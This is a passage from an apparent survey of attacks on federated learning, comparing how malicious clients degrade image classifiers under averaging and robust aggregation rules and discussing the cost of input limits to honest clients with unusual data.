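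The table shows error rates, in per cent, when two of the 20 clients are malicious and the server uses plain averaging. Guessing gives an error of 90 per cent. In the "reversed training" attack, the malicious clients train their models to be wrong but then randomise them as the protocol requires.

| Data and network | No attack | Random valid reports | Reversed training | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
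| MNIST, small network | 11.3 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 89.1 |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 18.9 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 32.9 | 60.8 | 71.9 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 86.0 |

When Multi-Krum replaced the average, attackers needed 20 to 25 per cent of the clients to do significant damage on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but only 5 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Stronger privacy also made LDP-FL easier to attack, as the formula suggests, because a smaller ε moves the two values further apart. The other two protocols that Wang, Tong and colleagues tested place no limit on what a client uploads.

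### What confining attackers to data poisoning gains

Boudou and colleagues' stability result partly shows, for convex losses, how much an operator gains by forcing clients to compute their updates from data. The table gives the amount that f malicious clients among n add to the model's sensitivity to a single honest data point. This increase is of the order of f/(n − f) under data poisoning and √(f/(n − 2f)) under gradient attacks.

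| Malicious clients out of 100 | Data poisoning | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

These values leave out constant factors, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.58 may not be real. Boudou and colleagues' proof that gradient attacks can do this much harm applies only when at least a third of the clients are malicious. For 20 malicious clients out of 100, they give only an upper limit for gradient attacks, of the order of √(f/(n − f)), or 0.5. In a numerical test with 15 clients, gradient attacks caused clearly larger errors on new data even when fewer than a third were malicious. It is not known whether the gap in that range is more than a constant factor.

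The gain is only in the model's performance on new data. Earlier work found that both kinds of attacker can raise the loss on the honest training data by about the same amount.

Clipping updates provides some of the gain. In the proof for gradient attacks, half of the honest clients send the longest gradient the loss allows, and the other half send its opposite. The attackers send a vector at least twice as long, which makes the aggregation rule discard one of the honest groups. A limit on length would exclude this attack, but it wouldn't be enough for the better guarantee, because the proof for data poisoning also uses the fact that each malicious update is the gradient of a convex loss on a fixed dataset.

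### When a plain average beats robust aggregation

Confining attackers can also change which aggregation rule is best. Peng and colleagues studied malicious clients that change only labels and compute their updates correctly. Let δ be the poisoned share of clients, ξ the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and A the same distance for a poisoned client. The remaining error is of the order of δ²A² with a plain average but depends on ξ instead with a robust rule, because such rules do not reliably separate unusual honest clients from malicious ones.

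The errors compared below are in units of ξ², omit constant factors, and assume that A is about as large as ξ. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each entry. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average.

| Rule | Order of the error | δ = 10% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
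| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |

No rule that treats all clients alike can do better than the order of δ² in this case.

For softmax regression with K classes and features that are never negative, Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most 2√K times the greatest length of any client's average feature vector. Bounding the features therefore bounds A. If attackers could also fabricate features without limit, or could invent their updates, A could be arbitrarily large and the guarantee for the plain average would be worthless.

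In the experiments, one client in ten was poisoned. When each honest client held pictures of a single class, every rule lost accuracy, but the plain average was the most accurate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When all clients held similar data, the plain average did noticeably worse than the robust rules in softmax regression on MNIST. An operator who can enforce an input bound may therefore do better with a plain average, but only if the honest clients' data differ a lot.

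### The cost to honest clients

Honest clients sometimes have true values outside the permitted range. Suppose a model without an intercept predicts a river's rise from rainfall. One client has recorded 10 millimetres of rain and a rise of 5 centimetres, and another has recorded 60 millimetres and 30 centimetres. Both records fit a slope of 0.5. If the rule allows at most 20 millimetres and the second client cuts its rainfall to 20 but keeps the rise of 30 centimetres, least squares gives a slope of 1.3. If the client discards the record instead, the slope stays at 0.5, but the model has no data on heavy rain, which matters most for flood warnings.

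Limits on updates reduce the influence of clients that disagree with the majority, even if all their values are ordinary. Suppose that the best value of a parameter is 0 for nine honest clients' data and 10 for a tenth's. With squared errors, the plain average settles at 1. If the server clips every gradient at length 1, the model settles at 0.11, and with the unsquared penalty it goes to 0. The result would be the same if the tenth client were an attacker. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that in applications such as content moderation, discarding outliers may mean ignoring the views of minorities.

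The systems that check updates leave this problem to the clients. Lycklama and colleagues assume honest clients clip their own updates to fit the limit. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume honest updates always pass the public check, since a client can test its update beforehand and has no reason to join a round in which it would fail. A client with unusual data would then drop out, and the model would learn nothing from that data.
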